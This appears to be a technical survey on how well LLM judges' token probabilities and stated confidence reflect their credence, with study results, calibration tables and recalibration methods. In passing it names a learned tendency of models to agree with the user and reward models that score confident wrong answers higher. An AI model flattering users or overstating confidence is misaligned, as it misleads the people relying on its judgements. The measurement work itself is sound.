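Other judges read two responses together and name the better one. They can have a position bias, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes as a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and average the two probabilities. If the judge prefers the paragraph for A with probability 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the average is 0.75.

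Averaging the two orders can hide a judge that ignores the content. A judge that always picks the paragraph it reads first might give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, which average to 0.5, the same as for a judge with no preference that gives 0.5 in both orders. Averaging also assumes that the bias shifts probabilities by equal amounts in each direction. If the bias instead adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the first paragraph, the preference without the bias is 0.79 rather than 0.75.

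Paired verdicts have another drawback for a study of deception. The judge reads both paragraphs before it answers, so its probability reflects their combined effect, even if the prompt asks which answer is true. To measure how far the paragraph for A misled the judge, the researcher needs one probability from the judge when it sees only that paragraph and another when it sees neither.

### The step from token to credence

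By definition, p(yes) is the probability that the judge's next token is a yes, given the prompt and given that the token is a verdict. A researcher who treats p(yes) as the judge's credence in the claim has to assume that the two are equal, so that a judge with credence 0.7 would write "Yes" 70% of the time.

Training on ordinary text partly supports this assumption. The training loss is the log score of the next token, so a model does best by giving "Yes" a probability of 0.7 if texts like the prompt continue with "Yes" 70% of the time. But this probability is a forecast of what people write, so it is a good credence in the claim only to the extent that those people were right.

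Reinforcement learning can break the link. Suppose developers reward a judge with 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If the judge's credence in the claim is c and it writes "Yes" with probability p, its expected reward is

cp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

When a judge's credence c in "Yes" is above 0.5, its average reward rises steadily with p, the probability that it writes "Yes". At a credence of 0.6, the average reward is 0.52 if the judge writes "Yes" 60% of the time and 0.60 if it always does. Training therefore pushes p towards 1 whether the credence is 0.6 or 0.95. The verdict is still the best available, but p no longer distinguishes slight confidence from near certainty.

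The evidence fits this account. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models, which are trained only on text, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback worsen their calibration, even when accuracy improves. Other causes may contribute, including a learned tendency to agree with the user.

### Verdicts that follow written reasoning

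Judge models often write an explanation before giving a verdict, so the probability of each verdict token depends on that explanation. If the explanation ends with "So the paragraph's conclusion is false", then "No" is almost certain to follow, even if the model would have given "Yes" and "No" similar probabilities before writing it.

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much the verdict distribution narrows when a judge model writes a short explanation before its verdict. When GPT-4o chose between two responses from RewardBench without explaining, the standard deviation of its verdicts averaged 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. With an explanation first, it averaged 0.002. For a choice between two options, a standard deviation of 0.065 corresponds to a probability of about 0.996 for the favoured response, and 0.002 corresponds to 0.999996, so GPT-4o was already very confident without an explanation.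 The distribution narrowed in all twelve comparisons the paper reports. In the study of emotion ratings, turning on thinking likewise pushed the probability of the favoured rating close to 1 in all three reasoning models.

Explaining first can still improve a judge's verdicts, so the prompt that gives the most accurate verdicts can also give the least informative probabilities. With Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller judge, explaining first raised accuracy at choosing the better RewardBench response from 69% to 74%.

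Ma and colleagues point out that a model can assign high probability to the tokens of its final answer even after a wrong derivation. In their tests on mathematics questions, the probabilities of the answer's tokens did not reflect uncertainty that had appeared in the derivation. Confidence based only on the answer's tokens had a higher ECE than confidence averaged over the whole solution for every combination of model and dataset, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

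To recover that doubt, the researcher can sample many chains of reasoning and average the readings. In probability terms,

P(yes) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(yes | reasoning)

where the sum runs over all the chains the judge might write. Suppose she samples ten chains. Seven end with p(yes) at 0.99 and three with p(yes) at 0.02, so the average is 0.70. A single run would have given 0.99 or 0.02, and neither describes a judge that reaches "Yes" about 70% of the time.

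This average measures how often the judge's reasoning ends in "Yes", which can differ from the reading without any reasoning, because a judge that must answer at once has not worked through the question. A precise average also takes many chains. With ten chains and a true average of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14. The difference between a reading before the paragraph and one after it would have a standard error of about 0.2, which is as large as the shift from 0.5 to 0.3 in the running example. With a hundred chains for each reading, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 0.065.

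### Tests against the rules of probability

Coherence tests are easy to run because they need no answer key. The researcher checks whether a judge's answers to related questions are consistent with each other, for example after reversing the order of two responses or swapping irrelevant labels. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one answer as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels. On everyday factual questions, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 30% towards the answer labelled new. Its written justifications never mentioned the labels, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

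Li, He and Li tested whether a language model's probabilities are consistent under negation. They took 160 items, each with exactly one of three labels. In one set, the label marks whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They asked the model, Qwen3.8-27B, whether the label was X, and separately whether it was not X. The two probabilities of "yes" should sum to 1. The sum differed from 1 by 0.293 on average across 480 pairs when the probabilities were read from the first token of the reply with thinking turned off.

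A researcher could use either question to measure the same credence, taking the probability that the label is X or 1 minus the probability that it is not X. This error would make the two results differ by 0.293 on average, more than the 0.2 by which the paragraph moves the receiver in the running example.

The model mostly erred towards "No". The two probabilities summed to about 0.74 on average, and in 196 of the 480 pairs the model rejected both the statement and its negation. It was just as reluctant to agree when Li and colleagues asked whether the label was one of the other two, so the word "not" doesn't fully explain the errors. Comparing a judge's readings before and after a message largely cancels a lean towards "No" if the lean is the same size both times, but not if it depends on the text.

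Other systems do better. Li and colleagues put the same questions to Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, and its answers missed by only 0.064. They also cite work in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly. The newest models have passed a harder test, the law of total probability, which requires the probability of an event to equal its average over the possible explanations. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol missed by 0.08 in log-odds on average and Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.12. Near even odds, a log-odds error of 0.08 changes a probability of 0.50 to 0.52. The models were inferring from records in the prompt, not judging someone's answer, so a persuasive paragraph might still cause larger errors.

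Different answers to paraphrases are harder to interpret. *FramingQA* (2026) asks for the same fact in many phrasings, plain and negated, some naming the right answer and others a wrong one. It finds that models answer inconsistently even though the evidence stays the same. But *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers to two paraphrases show a failure only if the paraphrases mean the same thing. "Is A true?" and "Is A well supported?" can reasonably get different answers. *Latent Coherence* asks some questions in three versions, which separates incoherence that persists across wordings from noise caused by rewording.

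A coherent judge can still be wrong. For example, a judge that assigns 0.5 to every question and its negation passes the negation test perfectly, but its probabilities give no information about which answer is correct. Incoherence is still a useful warning, because in every model that *Latent Coherence* tested, cases with larger violations tended to have larger errors.

### Calibration on JudgeBench

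We need cases with known answers to find out whether a reading of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. In each pair, one response is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle error. Tian, Han and colleagues tested 14 judges on JudgeBench in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) and measured confidence in three ways.

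For the token method, they normalised the judge's probabilities for the two verdicts and took the larger. For the sampling method, they asked for the verdict ten times, with some randomness, and took the share of replies that agreed with the majority. For the third method, the judge wrote down a confidence from 0 to 100. They report token results for eight of the judges:

| Judge | Accuracy (tokens) | Brier score (tokens) | ECE (tokens) | ECE (ten samples) | ECE (stated) |
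|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 78% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 48% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 28% | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 23% | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

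A judge that always gave its choice a probability of 1 would have an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate. GPT-4.1 came close, with an error rate of 0.37, an ECE of 0.34 and a Brier score of 0.35, so its token probabilities added almost no information to its verdicts. Seven of the eight judges had a Brier score worse than 0.25, which they would have got by giving each response a probability of 0.5 every time.

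DeepSeek-R1 is the exception, because its average confidence was at most about 85%, the sum of its accuracy and its ECE. R1 normally reasons at length before it answers, so this result is evidence against the idea that reasoning always pushes the verdict's probability close to 0 or 1.

Sampling gave nearly the same ECE as the tokens for most of these judges. The prompts put the verdict before the explanation, so a judge that doesn't reason first draws ten verdicts from the same distribution that the token method reads directly. Sampling helps more when each reply contains fresh reasoning. For R1 and two smaller models trained on its output, it had a lower ECE than stated confidence (0.07 against 0.12, 0.18 against 0.27, and 0.15 against 0.31). For OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, however, sampling was slightly worse, at 0.18 against 0.16.

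The lowest rows are a less reliable guide to overconfidence than the figures for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a judge with 23% accuracy must either strongly favor the wrong responses or be scored by a rule that counts some replies as wrong for another reason. The larger of two probabilities is always at least 0.5, so that judge has an ECE of at least 0.27 whatever its probabilities are. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

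*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found the same overconfidence in a separate test, which compared a judge's token probabilities with the actual winners of 490 pairs. When the judge gave the first response a probability above 0.8, the average probability was 0.98, but that response won only 61% of the time. When the judge gave it a probability below 0.2, the average was 0.03, but the response won 31% of the time. The probabilities carried some information, since the win rate was about twice as high in the top group as in the bottom one, but they were too extreme to be read literally as the chance of winning.

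### Ranking in "Auditing the Judge"

Overconfident probabilities can still rank answers usefully. Gulati and Wunder had three open models solve problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics). Each model then judged its own solutions, and its p(yes) served as a baseline for a probe on its internal activations. The table compares the ranking by p(yes) with the ranking by the written verdict alone, and gives the share of p(yes) values at most 0.02 or at least 0.98.

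| Judge and benchmark | Solutions that were wrong | AUROC of p(yes) | AUROC of the verdict | Extreme readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 0.87 | 0.58 | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 0.85 | 0.61 | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 68% |

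Most p(yes) values were close to 0 or 1, but they still ranked solutions far better than the verdicts did. If two solutions both get "Yes" but one has a p(yes) of 0.9999 and the other 0.98, the second is more likely to be wrong. p(yes) is therefore useful for choosing which solutions to check. The 5% of Gemma's GSM8K solutions with the lowest p(yes) contained 26% of its errors, while a random 5% would have contained about 5%.

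Gulati and Wunder report no ECE or Brier score, and all their results depend only on the order of the readings. Their study therefore supports using p(yes) to compare solutions, but it doesn't establish that solutions with a p(yes) of 0.98 are right 98% of the time.

Extreme readings are a particular problem for the log score. Suppose B is true and a paragraph lowers the judge's reading for B from 0.01 to 0.0001. The log score worsens by 4.6 nats, nine times the loss in the running example, even though the judge's verdict was already wrong and does not change. If the judge's readings near zero are not calibrated, the 4.6 nats may reflect mostly how much training sharpened its probabilities.

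### Access to token probabilities

A researcher who runs an open-weight judge can read the whole distribution. Commercial services return only the most probable tokens at each position, typically 20 according to Gulati and Wunder. They recalculated p(yes) under that limit and found almost no effect on ranking, with AUROC changing by less than 0.0001. Both verdicts were missing from the top 20 in at most 7 of 4,883 cases.

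The top-20 limit matters more for a measure of inaccuracy. If "Yes" is listed at 0.998 and no spelling of "No" reaches the top 20, the formula returns exactly 1, and the log score is infinite if the claim is false. The researcher can avoid this by putting an upper bound on the missing probability, since a missing token cannot be more probable than the last one listed. If the last token listed has a probability of 0.0001 and three spellings of "No" are missing, their total probability is at most 0.0003, so p(yes) is at least 0.9997.

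Published results give some idea of which closed models' token probabilities have been available. Tian and colleagues report them for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family but not for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the study of emotion ratings obtained them for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking both on and off, and for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, so a gap in Tian and colleagues' table doesn't prove that the provider withheld them. Sampling needs only the written verdicts, so it works even with a service that returns only text.

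## Confidence that a judge states in words

A researcher who can read only a judge's text can still ask it how probable it is that A is the true answer. The judge might reply "0.7", which looks more like a credence than any token probability does. But researchers ask for confidence in several ways, and the replies are about different propositions.

### What the number is about

| What the researcher asks for | Example | What the number describes |
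|---|---|---|
| A probability for a named outcome | "A is true: 0.3" | Whether A is true |
| A confidence rating after a verdict | "B, 70%" | Whether the judge's own verdict is right |
| A phrase, converted to a number | "Likely" | Depends on the conversion |
| Several verdicts, counted | B in seven replies out of ten | How often the judge chooses B |

In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), judges reasoned about two responses, A and B, named the better one, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely that verdict was to be correct. A rating of 80 means an 80% probability that A is better only if the verdict is A. If the verdict is B and ties aren't allowed, it means a 20% probability for A. If the judge can also declare a tie, the rating doesn't determine how the remaining 20% is divided between A and a tie.

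The difference matters most when a message changes the verdict. Suppose B is true, and the judge replies "B, 60%" before reading the paragraph arguing for A and "A, 70%" afterwards. Its confidence rating rises by ten points, but its credence in the true answer falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

How well calibrated a judge's ratings are also depends on what counts as correct. Radharapu and colleagues used the same prompt for pairs with one objectively right response and for pairs on which people had voted. One judge, Qwen 32B, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11 against the right answers and 0.19 against the votes.

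Confidence stated in phrases has to be converted into probabilities, and Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried two ways of doing this in *Just Ask for Calibration*. Their models chose from a list of phrases that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". One conversion gave each phrase the probability that people attached to it in a survey of 123 respondents. The other used the share of answers that were right when the model chose that phrase on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4 on science exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.148 with the survey and 0.028 with the model's own record. That record measures how reliable a phrase has been, which may differ from the confidence the phrase conveys to a reader.

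Repeated sampling can mean averaging stated probabilities or counting verdicts. If a judge replies "B, 60%" ten times, the average probability for B is 0.6, but the share of verdicts for B is 1. The average is still a probability for the proposition the judge was asked about. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation between replies but doesn't remove a bias they all share.

### A further output of the model

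A judge writes "70%" as it writes any other text, by choosing one token after another, so each number it could write has its own probability. For example, the judge might give 70 a probability of 0.5, 80 a probability of 0.3 and 90 a probability of 0.2. It will most often write 70, though the average of these numbers, weighted by probability, is 77.

The confidence a judge states doesn't have to match its probability of writing "Yes". A judge could write "Yes" 99% of the time and still state 70% confidence, because the 99% measures how often it gives that verdict, while the 70% is a statement about the claim. Training can also affect them differently, because a reward for correct verdicts doesn't depend on the confidence the judge states next.

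When a judge states its probability in words, the researcher can spell out the full proposition in the question and ask it in the same words with and without the paragraph. A verdict-token prompt also allows this, but it requires access to token probabilities, and a long explanation before the verdict can push those probabilities close to 0 or 1. A stated probability can still be an intermediate value, such as 0.6, after the judge has reasoned at length.

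The confidence numbers that judges state are coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that stated confidence mostly lies between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. If a judge rounds to the nearest tenth, a paragraph that lowers its credence from 0.74 to 0.66 appears to have no effect, because both round to 0.7, while a fall from 0.76 to 0.74 appears as a drop of 0.1. The judge may also be imitating people who write "90% sure" without having worked out a probability.

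Stated confidence also depends on the prompt's wording. Radharapu and colleagues varied the confidence scale and whether the prompt invited the judge to express doubt while reasoning. They measured miscalibration with the Kuiper statistic, an alternative to ECE that accumulates the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the confidence range. Llama 8B's miscalibration was 0.26 with a 0–1 scale and no invitation, and 0.14 with a 0–100 scale and the invitation. For a version of the model trained as a judge, the same change only reduced miscalibration from 0.21 to 0.18.

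A judge's stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked five small open models for the probability that a given answer to a trivia question was right. When they replaced an accepted alternative name for the right answer with the benchmark's standard name, stated confidence rose by 0.11 on average.

Across the four datasets, the models gave the standard right answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave the right answer more confidence in only 32% of pairs, the same in 46%, and less in 22%. Counting ties as half gives a score of 0.55, where chance is 0.5. The models did give much lower confidence, 0.18 on average, to answers taken from unrelated questions. This setting is closer to judging than most calibration tests are, because the model rates an answer that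 someone else has supplied.

Some training also rewards sounding sure, since reward models often score confident answers higher, including wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores lower than admitting uncertainty.

### Choosing the best of several responses

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* directly compares stated and token probabilities. Its main finding, however, is that a judge whose scores correlate reasonably well with reference scores across a whole dataset can still be poor at picking the best response to a particular prompt.

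The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four responses to each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and the study compared these scores with a stored reference score for each response. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 after removing differences between prompts. Picking the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

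In an example from the study, four responses have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Picking one at random gives 0.74 on average and picking the best gives 0.90, so capturing 21% of that improvement gives about 0.78.

The overall correlation looked better because most of the variation in scores was between prompts (74% for GPT-5's scores and 81% for the reference scores). A judge that gave 90 to every response on easy prompts and 50 to every response on hard ones could match the reference scores quite well overall without identifying the best response to any prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both responses the same score in 67% of comparisons within a prompt.

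Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs and raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. But in two small follow-up tests with four responses, comparing every pair captured less of the improvement than scoring each response separately (12% versus 26% with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and 69% versus 80% with GPT-5).

The study also asked the judge for a 95% confidence interval around each score. The intervals were too narrow, covering the reference score only 74% of the time, but stated uncertainty can be useful even when it is miscalibrated. The width of the intervals had a correlation of 0.26 with the gain from replacing the judge's choice with the best response, while the gap between the top two scores had a correlation of only 0.01.

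### The calibration test on 490 pairs

In the calibration test, the judge either chose between two responses, giving token probabilities for "A" and "B", or stated the probability that response A was better. The study sorted each kind of probability into five bins and compared the average with how often A actually won:

| Bin | Average stated probability | A won | Average token probability | A won |
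|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The mean error across the bins was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. In the top bin, stated probabilities were too high by 0.12 and token probabilities by 0.37. Stated probabilities also separated the extremes better. A won 12% of the time in their lowest bin and 76% in their highest.

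These means weight every bin equally, however many pairs it contains, so they are not ECEs. Weighting by the number of pairs would probably make the token probabilities look worse, because most of them were in the two outer bins, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37. The study doesn't report how many pairs each bin contains, and some of the irregular results in the middle bins may come from small samples.

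According to the study, the result comes from deliberation, because asking for a probability forces the judge to think about uncertainty. But the prompt called for a single number with no explanation, so the judge could not deliberate in writing. A simpler explanation is that the judge had learned to commit strongly to a verdict but had not learned to write only extreme probabilities.

A win in this test probably doesn't reflect a human preference or a correct answer. The study took its reference scores from an earlier project and doesn't say who or what produced them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data, with 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five sources of responses, one of them deliberately unhelpful. Its reference scores came from GPT-5. If the later study used those scores, A won when GPT-5 rated it higher, and the main test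 compared GPT-5's scores with other scores from the same version of GPT-5. Some of the apparent error could then be GPT-5's inconsistency.

The calibration result therefore supports reading a stated 0.88 as a somewhat inflated forecast of which response gets the higher rating. It doesn't establish how often an answer given 0.88 is true. A separate test in the study used objectively correct mathematics answers, and the judge captured 30% of the possible improvement, but that test didn't cover stated probabilities.

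Radharapu and colleagues got better evidence about correctness by testing seven judges on JudgeBench. For six of them, stated confidence ranked right verdicts above wrong ones better than token probabilities did, with AUROC higher by 0.02 to 0.21. For the seventh, Llama 8B, neither measure did better than chance. AUROC measures only ranking, so these results don't show which measure is closer to the actual chance that a verdict is right.

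### The 2023 results

The idea that models state better probabilities than they act on goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration*. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They compared stated confidence with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. The table gives the ECE for three of the models:

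| Model and method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ten samples | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4, one stated guess | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, four stated guesses | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Claude 1, ten samples | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Claude 1, one stated guess | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Claude 1, four stated guesses | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, ten samples | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
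| Llama-2-70B-Chat, one stated guess | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, four stated guesses | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, usually helped most on the harder questions. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. In the running example, the equivalent is to ask the judge for the probabilities of both A and B. Reasoning step by step before stating confidence didn't improve calibration.

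These results compare stated confidence with sampled answers, because most of the services did not provide token probabilities, but later writers often cite them as evidence that stated confidence beats token probabilities. The models were also rating their own answers. Lower ECE did not always mean better probabilities. For Llama-2 on TriviaQA, stating one guess halved the ECE, but its Brier score after a simple rescaling was 0.19, worse than the 0.16 for sampling.

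### When token probabilities do better

Kim and Kang's main experiment helps explain why later comparisons disagree. Each of their models answered a question and stated its confidence. Kim and Kang then kept the answer fixed and calculated the average probability of its tokens after different prompts. This token score had an AUROC of 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt clearly reversed which measure ranked answers better.

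The average token score rose from 0.15 to 0.73 between the two prompts. After a bare question, a model may be more likely to begin a full sentence than to give a short answer, which would make the answer's tokens improbable even when the model has no doubt about it. A token probability can therefore misrepresent the model's confidence if the researcher measures it where the model is unlikely to give a short answer. Kim and Kang scored whole answers rather than a verdict such as "Yes", so a judge's verdict tokens could be less sensitive to this effect.

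Token measures also have an advantage when a model almost always states high confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage. If nearly every answer gets 95%, small differences in token probabilities can still rank the answers that the stated numbers leave tied.

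Token measures were also better calibrated in machine translation. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) tested two models that translated from English into several languages. In five of the six combinations of model and language for Czech, Hindi and Japanese, the entropy of the token probabilities (how widely they are spread) was significantly better calibrated than all five formats for stating confidence. A single stated number may not summarise the doubts about all the separate word choices in a translation.

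These results don't support a general rule in favour of either measure. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues that token probabilities have a theoretical advantage because they come directly from the model's learned distribution and don't depend on the model reporting its own uncertainty. That is a good reason to use them to predict what the model will write, but a weaker reason to use them as credences, because a probability taken directly from the model's distribution over tokens may still not measure its credence.

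### Stated confidence and internal estimates

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes 2026 research on models' internals, which found that a model computes its confidence while generating an answer, stores it near the answer, and retrieves it when asked. The stored information explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. This is evidence against the view that the model makes up a plausible number at the end.

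A stored estimate can still be a poor guide to correctness. The same paper cites Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's internal activity represents stated confidence and its actual chance of being right along perpendicular directions. Shifting the activity along one direction therefore doesn't change its position along the other. Other researchers identified parts of models that raise stated confidence on wrong answers.

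Radharapu and colleagues tested whether a judge's internal activity predicts the correctness of its verdicts better than its stated confidence does. They trained a probe on 4,000 labelled examples to predict whether a verdict was right, then tested it on JudgeBench, which was not in the training data. The J1 models in the table are versions fine-tuned as judges.

| Judge | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
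|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Llama 70B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The probe had a much lower ECE for most judges but ranked verdicts only slightly better than stated confidence did. Its main advantage was probably having learned from the labels how often each judge was wrong. The results give little reason to think that these judges had information about which verdicts were wrong that their stated confidence left out.

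Stated confidence also changed too little with question difficulty. J1 Llama 8B was right 84% of the time on RewardBench, where its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. On JudgeBench, its accuracy fell to 55% and its ECE rose to 0.26. These figures imply its average stated confidence was about 0.84 on RewardBench and at most 0.81 on JudgeBench. It looked calibrated on the easier benchmark because its usual confidence happened to match its accuracy there.

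### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Developers can train a model's stated confidence directly. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed set of confidence tokens after its answer. It fine-tunes the model with a version of the Brier score that compares the numbers those tokens represent with whether the answer was right.

Suppose an answer has a two-thirds chance of being right. If the model states 67%, its expected Brier score is 0.22. The expected score rises to 0.28 if it states 90% and to 0.33 if it states 100%. Lower scores are better, so the model doesn't gain by overstating its confidence.

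Leng and colleagues instead changed the reward in reinforcement learning. They trained a reward model to favour high confidence only in good responses, then used it to train language models on about 20,000 prompts. They added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. This method relies on the reward model to identify good responses, whereas *ConfTuner* uses labels marking each answer as right or wrong.

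A judge has to assess answers from other writers, so training it on its own answers may not be enough. Kim and Kang recommend calibrating such checks on answers from the same source as the ones the model will rate. In the running example, the judge's training data would need to include persuasive paragraphs for false answers.

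## Correcting the readings against ground truth

A researcher who cannot retrain a judge can still correct its readings. Recalibration replaces each raw reading with an estimate of how often answers with that reading are right, so a verdict-token probability of 0.98 might become 0.6. It works for reward scores, token probabilities and stated confidence, but it needs cases with known answers.

### Fitting the correction

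The researcher first collects readings on claims already labelled true or false. For the running example, these could come from several hundred paragraphs by the same language model, on questions with known answers. With a reward model, each reading should be the difference between two scores, because a single score includes the unknown prompt constant.

The next step is to fit a function to these cases. A common choice is

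P(correct | s) = σ(a·s + b)

where s is the score gap or the log-odds of a probability reading. For a probability reading, a slope a between 0 and 1 pulls the readings towards 0.5, and b then raises or lowers all of them. The researcher chooses the a and b that give the lowest average log score on the labelled cases.

The token probabilities in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* would need a large correction. In its test on 490 pairs, the top bin had an average reading of 0.98 and a win rate of 61%, while the bottom bin had an average reading of 0.03 and a win rate of 31%. In log-odds, a straight line through these two points has slope a = 0.17 and intercept b = −0.21. It corrects a reading of 0.9 to 0.54, which is a forecast of which response gets the higher rating, not of the truth.

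The researcher can fit a monotone step function instead of a smooth curve. This assumes only that a higher reading never gets a lower probability. In the same test, the win rates in the five bins, from the lowest readings to the highest, were 31%, 57%, 38%, 36% and 61%. The middle three are out of order, so the fit merges them into a single step at their average, which is 44% if the bins are equally large. The step function can fit any rising curve, but it needs more labelled cases than a smooth curve to avoid fitting noise.

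For that reason, the last step is to check the fitted function on labelled cases that were not used to fit it. If the ECE is low on the cases used for fitting but high on the new ones, the function has overfitted.

Recalibrating with an increasing function never reverses the order of two readings, so it cannot make a judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It does not help a judge that gives every answer 0.5, but it greatly helps one that gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one, because it maps those readings to 1 and 0.

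### An encoder and a probe

The judge in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) is a small language model with 210 million parameters. It reads a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and outputs a probability that the candidate is right. The raw probabilities were already reasonably calibrated but somewhat too extreme, and dividing their log-odds by 1.75 made the calibration nearly perfect. This is temperature scaling, the special case in which b is zero, and here a is 1/1.75, or 0.57. It lowers 0.99 to 0.93 and 0.95 to 0.84 but keeps 0.5 at 0.5, so no verdict changes.

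Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues took their ground-truth labels from a much larger language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5. Eleven people checked a sample and agreed with the labels 97.5% of the time on average. The labels are good enough to show that 0.95 was too high, but not to settle whether answers at the top of the scale are right 97% or 99% of the time, since about one label in forty may be wrong. The judge also had a reference answer to compare with, which nobody can supply for a question that is still open.

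Radharapu and colleagues trained probes on judges' internal activity instead of starting from the judge's own number. Each probe is a linear function of the activations at the last token, usually in a middle layer, fitted with the Brier score. The table compares the probes with stated confidence on data other than JudgeBench: held-out questions like those used for training, and RewardBench, which was new to the probes and easier for the judges.

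| Judge | Training-type questions, stated ECE | Training-type questions, probe ECE | RewardBench, stated ECE | RewardBench, probe ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.174 | 0.075 | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.106 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.105 | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.128 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.213 | 0.069 | 0.007 | 0.190 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.074 | 0.018 | 0.078 | 0.140 |

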